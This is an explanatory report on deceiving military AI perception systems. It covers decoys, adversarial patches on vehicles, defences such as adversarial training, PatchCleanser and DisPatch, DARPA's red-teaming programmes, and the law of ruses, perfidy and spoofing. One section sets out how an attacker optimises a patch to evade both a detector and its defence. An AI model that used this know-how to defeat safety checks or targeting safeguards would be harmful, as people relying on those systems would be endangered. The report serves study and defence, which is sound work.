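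Maurin fought in Ukraine and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate the signals of military units. In January 2025, near Pokrovsk, Maurin radioed from a command post, pretending to be in a trench that Russian forces might have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, coming out to check. The call had deceived people and revealed who held the trench.

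Maurin wants armies to aim such deception at the software that sorts sensor data as well as at enemy commanders, but calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin sells decoys, so that caution carries some weight. Maurin argues that a false signature might fool a classifier at first, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake. The decoy may still take up some of the analysts' attention or the system's processing capacity before they reject it, though this too is a hypothesis.

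## How are military AI systems defended and tested against deception?

Researchers can make image recognition considerably harder to fool, but most defences reduce accuracy or speed, and many fail against an attacker who knows how they work. Almost all the published tests used civilian images, such as street scenes, pedestrians and traffic signs. DARPA, the American military research agency, did not announce a programme to test AI in ground vehicles and drones under battlefield conditions until 2025.

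### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacked images while it learns. The training software looks for the weights w that solve

min over w of: average of [ max over d of L(w, x + d, y) ]

The average runs over the training images x with their correct labels y, and L is the loss. The maximum runs over every alteration d the developer allows, such as changes of up to ε per pixel. In each round, the software searches for the alteration that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. With a ten-step search, a round takes about eleven times as much computation as a round of ordinary training. The network learns to resist only the kinds of alteration the developer allowed, so training on faint changes to every pixel may not help against a bold patch on a roof.

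*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. The 30 adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, recognised an average of 73.1% of normal images, 8.5 percentage points fewer than the same architectures with ordinary training. They recognised 46.7% when an attack changed each pixel by up to 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

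Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen. If an ordinary network recognised nothing under attack, adversarial training would give more correct answers overall once the share of attacked images exceeded

8.5 ÷ (8.5 + 46.7) ≈ 15%

This counts every image equally. An enemy would attack the images that matter most, so a smaller share could justify the cost.

Object detectors lose accuracy too, according to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which reviewed several adversarial training schemes and found a loss in every one. A better method can reduce the loss. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) retrained two models that recognise places from camera images, a task close to the map matching that drones use. The original models never found the right place under attack. After retraining,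 they found it in 47.3% and 55.3% of cases, and lost less than 5 points on normal images. Plain adversarial training did better under attack only when it lost 13 to 14 points on normal images.

Military developers may have too few labelled images for adversarial training. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried it on a car detector, using 780 images of the side street that Du and colleagues had used for their roof patterns, but training was unstable and the results were bad throughout. Their method, ARMOR, uses random patches instead of optimised ones. It first trains the detector on ordinary images, then on images with random patches on the cars and everything outside the labelled boxes blacked out. Blacking out the background raised the average confidence under the strongest attack from 0.25 to 0.59, but it also caused many false detections, probably because the network had learned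 that anything not black was a car. A final phase that mixed in ordinary images removed most of these false detections.

| Pattern on the car roof | Detector with ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital, designed without knowledge of the defence | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital, designed against the defence | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed, designed without knowledge of the defence | 0.38 | 0.75 |

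The numbers are average confidence scores, and a detector usually reports a car when its score is above 0.5. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack, the most effective version cut ARMOR's average to 0.48. Motion blur may be a bigger problem for a drone. It lowered ARMOR's confidence in cars without any pattern to 0.65, while the detector with ordinary retraining stayed at 0.95. A drone with this defence might miss more trucks without a pattern when moving fast.

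### A guaranteed answer

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a set size can change the answer for a given image. One such method, PatchCleanser, works with any image classifier. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to German road signs, assuming a single square patch covering 2.4% of the image. It uses 36 square masks, placed so that at least one completely hides the patch, wherever the patch is.

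The software masks one area of the image at a time and records the network's 36 answers. If they all agree, it accepts the answer. If they don't, it tries a series of second masks on each view that disagrees with the majority. When the first mask already hides the patch, the network keeps giving the right answer wherever the second mask goes. The software rejects a wrong answer caused by the patch, because the answer changes when one of the second masks hides the patch.

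The proof works only if the network recognises the unattacked sign under every pair of masks. Counting each mask paired with itself, there are

36 × 37 ÷ 2 = 666

pairs, and a single mistake among them means that the image gets no certificate. With ordinary training, a network called ResNet-50 passed on only 4.8% of the signs, because a mask in the middle can hide the digits of a speed limit. Training on masked images raised this to 60.0%. The price was a drop in accuracy on unattacked signs, from 99.2% without any defence to 93.7%.

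The same difficulty would probably arise with vehicles seen from above, because a roof print covers much of a car and a mask large enough to hide the print may hide most of the car too. Speed is another obstacle. At 30 images a second, the network has to run 1,080 times a second when its predictions agree across all the masks, and up to about 20,000 times when they don't.

PatchCleanser does better on everyday photographs. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a patch covering 2% of the image, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images only from 84.8% to 83.9%. The paper reports certifying 75.5% with its own method, which needs only one round of masks, but that method's guarantee looks doubtful. In the paper's tests, six masks hide any given patch, and the software trusts a minority answer only if it appears exactly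 six times. If the software also answered correctly under a seventh mask, one that left the patch visible, the right label would appear seven times and the software would choose the majority answer, which the patch may control.

Object detectors are harder to certify because an image can contain many objects. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), DetectorGuard was the first method with a proof against patches that hide objects, and it reduced normal performance by less than 1%. That figure doesn't measure how many objects the proof covers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) certified models that list everything in a picture, and reached a guaranteed average precision of 44.9% on a standard dataset of everyday scenes.

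Defences that come with a proof, called certified defences, can be less effective in practice than those without one. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences on models that detect people. In one test, a patch cut YOLOv3's average precision to 32%. Two certified methods raised it to about 69%, and the best three uncertified ones raised it to about 87%. The certified methods also require the defender to assume a maximum number and size of patches, and a truck painted all over would exceed any such limit.

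### Checks over time and between sensors

A truck doesn't disappear between one video frame and the next, so software can combine several frames to correct occasional detection errors. But combining frames can make a persistent error worse. Suppose the software reports a truck only if the detector finds one in at least three of five frames. If random errors make the detector miss the truck in 5% of frames, the software reports it 99.9% of the time. If a patch makes the detector miss it in 60% of frames, the software reports it only 32% of the time, compared with 40% using a single frame.

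Software could instead raise an alarm when a tracked vehicle vanishes without leaving the picture, but trees, smoke and bridges that hide the vehicle would also trigger it. *FlyTrap* showed, with its redesigned umbrella patterns, that an attacker can plan for such checks.

Comparing sensors involves a different choice. Suppose that paint makes the colour camera's detector miss 60% of trucks, while the thermal camera's detector misses 10%, independently of the first. If the software accepts a truck that either camera reports, it misses

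0.6 × 0.1 = 6%

of them. If it requires both cameras to agree, it misses

1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 64%

Reporting a target when any one camera detects it protects well against hidden trucks, but a decoy then has to fool only one camera. Requiring the cameras to agree protects better against decoys but makes hiding easier. A designer who wants protection against both has to add another sensor or send disagreements to a person.

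### Recognising unfamiliar images

An adversarial patch usually looks unlike anything in the training data, so software can search for parts of an image that don't belong. *DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to redraw the whole picture in two passes, filling in alternate squares of a checkerboard from the squares around them. The software then compares the redrawn picture with the original and replaces the pixels that changed a lot with their redrawn versions. With this defence, detectors reached an average precision of 89.3% against patches meant to hide objects, and patches meant to create false objects succeeded 24.8% of the time.

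The software always forms two groups, so it replaces some pixels even in an untouched picture. Ma and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because the new pixels resemble normal ones. That may not hold for a new type of vehicle, since a generator that wasn't trained on pictures of it might redraw the parts that make it recognisable.

Speed varies enormously between defences, as three of the uncertified ones that Zheng and colleagues tested show:

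| Defence | How it works | Average precision under attack | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – |
| SAC | Finds the patch's outline and removes it | 60.9% | 44 milliseconds |
| NutNet | Removes blocks that look unlike clean images | 76.5% | 71 milliseconds |
| PAD | Removes areas that don't match the rest of the image | 76.1% | About 30 seconds |

A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers about 2 metres while NutNet processes an image, and 900 metres while PAD processes one. A drone's small computer might take longer. *PatchBlock* (2026), a defence designed for such computers, restored a classifier's accuracy from 0% to as much as 77.9%, though this best result came from a laptop.

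PAD also did worse on photographs of printed patches than on digital ones, because it sometimes misidentified people as patches and removed them. All these methods depend on what their developers expect a patch to look like. Most of them helped little against patches that resembled natural pictures, though those patches were also less effective to begin with. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on 94 types of patch, which helped even against some types left out of the training. Against one of these, SAC's average precision rose from 4% to 71%, but another defence's rose only from 18% to 22%.

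### When the attacker knows the defence

An attacker who knows that software is looking for patches can include it in the search for a pattern. Instead of minimising only the detector's score, the attacker's program minimises

detector's score for the target + a × defence's suspicion of the patch

where a sets how much the second term counts. The result may be slightly less effective against the detector alone, but it works against both together. If a defence removes areas with abrupt changes in colour, for example, the program will favour smooth patterns.

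Testing a defence only against patches designed without knowledge of it can make it look much better than it is. In the ARMOR study, the detector's average confidence in detecting cars under the rival defences was 0.31 to 0.48 against a pattern designed without knowledge of them. Against patterns that took the defence or its underlying detector into account, average confidence fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, and the detector would usually have missed the car. Saxena and colleagues report 85.7% accuracy under attack for their traffic signs, but they designed the patches against the undefended network. Their certified accuracy of 60.0% is the safer figure because it holds for every patch of the assumed size.

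Keeping the defence secret helps only until the enemy captures a working drone or guesses which published method it uses. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers who knew which defence was in use easily got past SAC. PAD held up better than the other defences they tested, partly because its complexity makes a successful pattern hard to compute, though a better search method might overcome that. PAD is also currently far too slow for a drone in flight.

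### What human review can add

Alhajjar recommends keeping people "in or on the loop", meaning that they approve each action or supervise the system and can intervene. Alhajjar argues that people can recognise an attack and correct the machine, but gives no measurements to support this. The argument is convincing for a truck with zebra stripes, but much less so for pixel changes too faint to see or a decoy that would also fool a person.

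Reviewers also need time. If 20 drones each send one question a minute and a careful answer takes 10 seconds, the answers require

20 × 10 = 200 seconds

of work every minute, more than three people can do. A single reviewer would have three seconds for each question and might start approving whatever the software suggested. An army could measure this by slipping known decoys and disguised vehicles into the video during exercises and counting how many the reviewers catch at a realistic pace.

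### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose that a detector finds the target in all of 300 random trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a perfect score would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

This conclusion applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose that the detector always fails under one in every 1,000 combinations of paint, angle and light, and never under the others. The chance that 300 random trials include none of the bad combinations is

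0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

so the detector would probably get a perfect score. An enemy who found one of the bad combinations could then use it every time, and the failure rate would be 100%. The 1% limit doesn't cover attacks, because an enemy doesn't choose conditions at random.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on drone images of a car park, random patterns on the roofs lowered a retrained detector's average confidence only from 0.94 to 0.93, while patterns designed to fool it lowered the average to 0.43.

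Armies can look for weaknesses in these systems with a red team, a group that plays the enemy. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, since a real enemy may have more time or a better method. Certification by mathematical proof limits the worst case, but only for the adversarial patches that the proof covers.

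### What the rules require

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing to show that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. It applies to weapons, so it doesn't cover software that only searches satellite images. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, call for systems to be tested for clearly defined uses throughout their lives. None of these documents sets a maximum failure rate or lists the attacks that a system must withstand.

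Practice appears to lag behind the American rule. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the Pentagon has only a limited ability to test AI systems in service for weaknesses of this kind, and the risks on the battlefield remain "largely unknown". *SABER* also notes that nobody has demonstrated the attacks in operational settings, so the danger could be smaller or larger than laboratory results suggest.

### From GARD to SABER

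DARPA had already spent several years on defences in a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Existing defences tended to stop only particular attacks, and DARPA wanted ones that work against broad classes of attack. DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's public results, including Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which developers can use to attack and defend their own models. Google contributed sample defences for researchers to study. The programme also produced APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 images for testing detectors against physical patches.

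In March 2024, DARPA official Matt Turek said that the GARD programme had built state-of-the-art defences against noise patterns and physical attacks, and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools. He did not name any vehicle or weapon that uses the defences in the remarks quoted by DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for the following year, because the programme was ending.

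Its successor in this field, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), concentrates on attack. DARPA announced it in March 2025 in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, which noted that most earlier demonstrations had taken place in laboratory conditions. SABER is to build a red team that combines physical deception, electronic warfare and computer intrusion with attacks on the AI itself. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, sensors or data links.

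The red team will attack a drone with colour and thermal cameras, and off-road vehicles from DARPA's RACER programme, which carry colour cameras and laser scanners. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants to consider effects on several sensors, so a pattern that fools only the colour camera may not be enough. DARPA will also vary how much the red team knows about each system. This could show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge, which is unclear from the published field tests of printed patches.

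SABER should last about two years, with four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, and then a second round with drones. In February 2026, DARPA announced a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems, and more may follow, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). If the schedule started with that contract, the ground vehicle exercises would run until about March 2027 and the drone exercises until the end of that year. No results are public yet. DARPA has completed the final experiment of another program, RACER, and describes its technology as ready to move into military and commercial use.

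## What follows in law and in a crisis when a machine is deceived?

The law generally allows armies to deceive each other's machines, as long as they don't fake a protected status, such as that of an ambulance. It is much less settled on who is responsible when a deceived weapon kills civilians. No treaty deals specifically with deceiving AI, so lawyers have to apply rules written with human enemies in mind.

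### Ruses, perfidy and attacks

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977 to protect war victims. It permits ruses, such as camouflage and decoys, which mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule of the law of war. A manual on air and missile warfare also lists "false electronic, optical or acoustic means to deceive the enemy" as ruses. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) finds that this description fits adversarial examples very well.

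Perfidy abuses the enemy's respect for the law. A soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots commits perfidy, because the trick works only on an enemy who spares people who surrender. If such tricks became common, soldiers would stop trusting real surrenders. A separate rule forbids the misuse of protective emblems such as the red cross.

Whoever carries out an attack has the strictest duties. An attacker must check that the target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. A defender must also take constant care to spare civilians, but doesn't have to weigh harm to them against the military gain.

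A deceived weapon blurs these roles, because one side launches it and the other influences what it hits. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, illustrates this with a fictional massacre. An army has toy turtles handed out at a market. Their pattern makes the enemy's automatic guns recognise them as rifles, and the guns shoot the people carrying them. Researchers at MIT did 3D-print a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% confidence. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles would be an attack, carried out through the enemy's guns, because the aim was to kill civilians. When the aim is less clear, Kwik asks whether the deceiver could foresee the violence.

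### A truck painted to confuse a detector

The zebra stripes on Russian supply trucks are a ruse, because they hide a military vehicle without imitating anything the law protects. On a broad reading of "attack", an act that seriously harms the enemy's military capacity can count as one even if it injures nobody. But Kwik points out that this would change little here, since a weapon that fails to recognise its target usually becomes less dangerous to civilians.

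The painter would have more to consider if the drone missed the truck and then searched for another target. On a road with civilian traffic, that could be a bus. But few people who paint trucks know the enemy's software well enough to predict this.

The drone's user remains the attacker and has to expect camouflage. If the user retrains the detector to recognise camouflage stripes and a drone then mistakes a delivery van's logo for them, the user can hardly blame the error on the camouflage.

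### A tank that registers as an ambulance

Painting a red cross on a tank is a clear misuse of the emblem. The law is less clear about a pattern that means nothing to people but makes a detector label the tank an ambulance.

Kwik describes one reading in which a machine is an extension of its user's will, so deceiving it deceives the user and may be perfidy. Kwik prefers a second reading, that only a human can be the victim of perfidy, because a machine just carries out its program. But the argument for perfidy is stronger if an operator sees the label "ambulance" on a screen and cancels the strike, because the pattern that produced the label has then deceived a person.

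Under Kwik's preferred reading, the same pattern might be legal against a fully autonomous drone and illegal against one with an operator, although the danger to real ambulances could be the same. An army that had lost soldiers to disguised tanks might make its drones less likely to spare anything that looked like an ambulance, whether or not a person had seen the false labels.

What the deceiver knew also matters. An army that tries out patterns in battle may learn only that drones ignore tanks with a certain pattern, and never find out whether the drones classify them as ambulances, as trees or as nothing at all. It would be hard to prove that such an army meant to abuse the protection of ambulances. An army that had designed the pattern on a captured detector would know how the detector classified the tank. The offence is more serious if the tank uses the deception to attack than if it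 merely escapes.

The user has to expect fake ambulances but can't respond by firing at every ambulance, because one side's breach doesn't release the other from its duties.

A similar trick would make a drone's software report dozens of civilians on the roof of a command post, so that the drone breaks off its attack. Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, because the ban on shielding exists to keep real people out of danger and the roof is empty.

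### A spoofed drone that comes down on a town

Kwik wrote about deception aimed at AI, but satellite spoofing raises the same question of who controls the weapon. The Oslo Manual, a 2020 text by legal experts, covers the hacking of weapons. Under its Rule 45, a person who seizes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, according to the degree and duration of that control. A spoofer usually has only partial control. Applied to spoofing, the manual and Kwik would assign the attacker's duties as follows:

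| What the spoofer wanted or expected | Oslo Manual | Kwik |
|---|---|---|
| To hit a chosen target | Spoofer | Spoofer |
| To make the drone hit civilians or strike indiscriminately | Spoofer | Spoofer |
| Foresaw indiscriminate strikes but did not seek them | User, though the spoofer may breach a defender's duties | Spoofer |
| Could not foresee where the drone would do harm, if anywhere | No specific rule | User |

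William Boothby, who helped write a leading manual on cyber warfare, uses the word "parry" for a defence that turns violence away from its target without choosing a new one. In that case, he would leave the attacker's duties with the user. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* also finds it difficult to call mere deflection an attack. Boothby's test depends on what the defender wanted and Kwik's on what the defender could know, so they disagree about a defender who knows that a diverted drone will hit houses but doesn't want it to.

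Britain faced a version of this problem in the Second World War. According to Kwik, it sent Germany false intelligence reports, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted only to protect their military sites, but bombs diverted from those sites would still land elsewhere.

Kwik holds the deceiver responsible mainly because even a careful user often can't detect an adversarial pattern in advance. That argument is weaker for satellite spoofing, which any drone user should expect near a defended site. A user who sends an armed drone past a town could choose another route, or a warhead that arms only near the target.

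The defender's position changes if the spoofing is routine. Suppose that 2% of the area where a diverted drone might fall is built up. A single drone is unlikely to hit a building, but if the defender diverts 50, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about two in three. Kwik acknowledges that it is hard to say how likely harm must be before it counts as foreseeable. Still, a defender who can push drones out to sea and pushes them over a suburb instead would probably breach the duty of constant care.

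A court would also have to establish what the spoofer intended. Kwik suggests inferring this from the technique. A backdoor lets the deceiver control the timing and the result, so the result was probably intended. Someone who poisons training data months earlier can't know where the weapon will fly. A spoofed drone's crash site is weak evidence of intent, because it is difficult to steer a drone precisely with false GPS signals.

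### Should a person always decide?

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that AI's odd errors strengthen the case for human control. Slightly altered pictures of school buses made a neural network label them as ostriches, a mistake no person would make. Researchers also used a cheap projector to make an AI system read a stop sign as a speed limit. Even if autonomous weapons one day make fewer errors than soldiers on average, they could still make a disastrous one that any soldier would have avoided. A person who decides on each strike would be a "fail-safe" against such errors.

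These examples show that people can see through some deceptions that fool AI, but they don't show that a tired operator would do so in battle. Amoroso and colleagues also mention that researchers altered a picture of a truck so that the AI still labelled it correctly but based its explanation entirely on the cloudy sky. An enemy could therefore interfere with the explanations that are supposed to help people check the machine, which may make the operator's job harder.

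One objection to human control is that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. There is at least one deadly example of operators trusting a machine that was wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a returning British jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified it as an incoming missile. Liao sees the danger as a reason to define which decisions must stay in human hands, not to give up on human control.

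Another objection to human control is that people are too slow. The Patriot's operators had about a minute to decide, and a Hornet's final dive lasts less than ten seconds. Even supporters of human control accept some exceptions. Amoroso and colleagues describe Israel's Iron Dome and other purely defensive systems as unproblematic because they protect people by reacting faster than a human could.

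An operator also needs a radio link. If a person had to confirm every strike in its last seconds, an enemy could stop the drone by jamming the link, without knowing anything about its AI. A drone that aborts its attack when it loses the link is safer for civilians but easy to defeat. If it continues instead, nobody can notice a mistake. Armies can reduce the problem by having a person approve a particular target while the link still works. This works much better for a truck already in view than for a search that lasts hours.

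Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the forum decides by consensus.

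The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. Amoroso and colleagues point out that deception makes unpredictability harder to define, because a weapon that is predictable in tests may become unpredictable when an enemy manipulates its input.

### From a false reading to a crisis

A stray drone could start a crisis if the country where it lands mistakes it for an attack. Ukrainian drones did stray into NATO airspace in 2026, possibly because of spoofing. When a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022, Ukraine blamed Russia, but Poland and NATO soon concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile. The allies had waited for evidence, and nobody retaliated.

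Air defence crews have less time to wait. The RNT Foundation's *ICAO Cites Threats to Civil Aircraft fm GNSS Disruption* attributes 38 deaths in December 2024 to Russia firing on an Azerbaijani airliner it had not identified. The incident shows how deadly misidentification can be, though it does not show that deception caused the error.

False warning data could be even more dangerous. David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in IEEE Spectrum that AI can influence a nuclear decision even if a person makes it, because AI helps select and interpret what leaders learn from satellites and other sensors. If false input causes that AI to make errors, leaders may act on a false picture of events.

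Danks recommends keeping people involved wherever possible, but doubts that this is enough in intelligence work. Some sensors process data themselves and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when an analyst wants to check it. Even if it does, the analyst may not have time to look at it.

False nuclear warnings have occurred by accident. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on American screens as a large Soviet missile attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight reflected by clouds for missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. No one is publicly known to have deliberately fooled AI in a nuclear warning system.

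In 1979, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. A simple calculation shows why a second source helps so much. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on a particular night is 1%, and that a sensor detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1% of quiet nights. If it raises the alarm, the chance of a real attack is

0.01 × 0.99 ÷ (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 50%

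If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also raises the alarm, the chance is

0.01 × 0.99² ÷ (0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01²) = 99%

But if both alarms come from the same AI model or the same false data, the second adds no evidence, and the chance is still 50%. An attacker who can fool both sensors with one trick can therefore make a false alarm look far more credible than it should.

Deception can also put the blame on the wrong state. Hackers can imitate another group's code, and a false GPS signal doesn't identify its sender. Clements and colleagues traced the bursts of GPS interference over Europe to a Russian satellite more than a year after a researcher noticed them, and leaders in a crisis would not have that long. A third country could in theory divert one rival's drone into another's territory, but no such case is publicly known.

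Beyond the early steps, these chains of events are mostly speculation. Liao told VOA that concrete scenarios are still lacking for how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

### Condemned but not stopped

Two UN agencies have condemned interference with satellite navigation, but they have not stopped Russia from interfering. In June 2025, after Latvia and Finland presented evidence, the Council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, gave Russia 30 days to stop. Russia did not respond, according to Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency. An ICAO Council decision records that North Korea let a similar deadline pass.

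That October, according to ICAO, its Assembly passed two resolutions condemning both countries for breaching the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and urging them to comply. Russia also failed to regain its seat on the Council. AVweb's *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked* mentions navigation interference among the concerns, but Russia had lost the seat after invading Ukraine, so it is unclear how many votes it lost because of the interference.

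The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets the rules for radio, forbids all stations to transmit false or misleading signals. Its constitution lets states run military radio installations freely, but even these must avoid harmful interference as far as possible. ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* collects the decisions of the board that handles complaints. In 2025, the board noted that Russia was interfering deliberately to protect its infrastructure, and that a war between two countries doesn't excuse them from their obligations to others. By March 2026, the interference was also affecting mobile phone networks, and Latvia had received no reply to its complaints.

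The board had more success with Israel, after complaints from Jordan and Egypt. Israel first reported that it had found no matching source on its territory. After meetings in July 2025, it promised to transmit only against imminent and verifiable threats, for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By the board's last meeting of that year, there had been no further complaints, and the board considered the cases resolved.

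Israel's promise suggests that the ITU can help when a government is willing to negotiate, but the evidence of success predates the 2026 war with Iran. Even a 15-minute transmission can affect an airliner for longer, because some receivers take more than half an hour to recover.

In November 2026, the ITU's member states agreed at a conference in Doha to make satellite systems more resilient through cooperation, research and technical assistance. The summary in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) lists no new penalty for interference.

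### What the US and China said in November 2026

When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

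No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, VOA reports. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It is also unclear what counts as a major operation, and a single drone strike might not count even if it started a crisis.

An earlier agreement was narrower but better documented. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official accounts, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024).

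Neither agreement would prevent the kind of deception that worries Danks. A president could personally order a strike because of a falsified satellite image without breaking either one. A US-China plan from September 2026 may be more useful. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to improve crisis communication between their militaries. If the channel works, one side could ask the other about a suspicious warning before acting on it, though it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.
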